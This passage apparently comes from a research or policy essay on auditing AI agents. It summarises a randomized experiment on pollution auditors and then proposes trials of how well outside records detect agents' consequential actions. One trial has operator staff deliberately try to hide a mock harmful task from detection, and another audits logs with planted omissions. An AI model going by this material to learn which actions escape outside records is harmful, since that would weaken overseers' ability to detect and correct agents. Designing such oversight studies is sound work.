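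Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to such audits. They put half the plants in each region, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
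- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

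This is strong evidence that payment and supervision affect what auditors report, at least in that setting. It bears directly on plans to let an operator choose and pay the company that stores its log or compares its records. That company may want the operator to renew its contract even if it has no stake in the agent. The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts together. It also tested false measurements, which a technician could check by measuring again. But if an auditor overlooks a missing log entry, a second auditor can catch it only if another record of the action survives.

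### Trials that could settle the disputes

To measure coverage, a neutral team could record everything agents do at about 50 operators for a month, including model calls, programs run and files changed. Reviewers would mark the consequential actions. A separate team would then try to find those actions using only the records that an auditor could get from banks, mail providers and other outsiders. The share it found would replace the invented 6% in the coverage model.

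That figure would describe ordinary actions, so the trial would also need people who try to avoid detection. It could give some of each operator's staff a harmless version of a harmful task, such as passing a planted customer list to a researcher who plays the buyer, and pay them a bonus if they leave no outside record. If the second team found 60% of ordinary consequential actions but only 5% of those that staff tried to hide, outside records would be useful mainly against accidents and careless operators. If it found a similar share of both, the sceptics' main objection would be much weaker. At least one AI laboratory should take part, because results from firms that use another company's model would be weak evidence about agents inside a laboratory.

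To test whether services would participate, researchers could offer randomly chosen mail and payment companies either free receipt software alone or the software plus a small fee for each receipt. A year later, they would count how many companies still issued receipts and check whether operators had moved their agents' work to companies that did not issue them, as the experience in Ecuador suggests they might.

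To test the effect of auditor independence, researchers could plant known omissions in the logs of willing operators and randomly divide the audits into four groups. In two groups the operator would choose and pay the auditor, and in the other two a central fund would assign and pay one. One group in each pair would also face unannounced repeat audits. This would separate two of the effects that the Gujarat experiment had to combine. About 40 audits per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between two groups as large as the one in Gujarat, but more would be needed if a few auditors did most of the audits.
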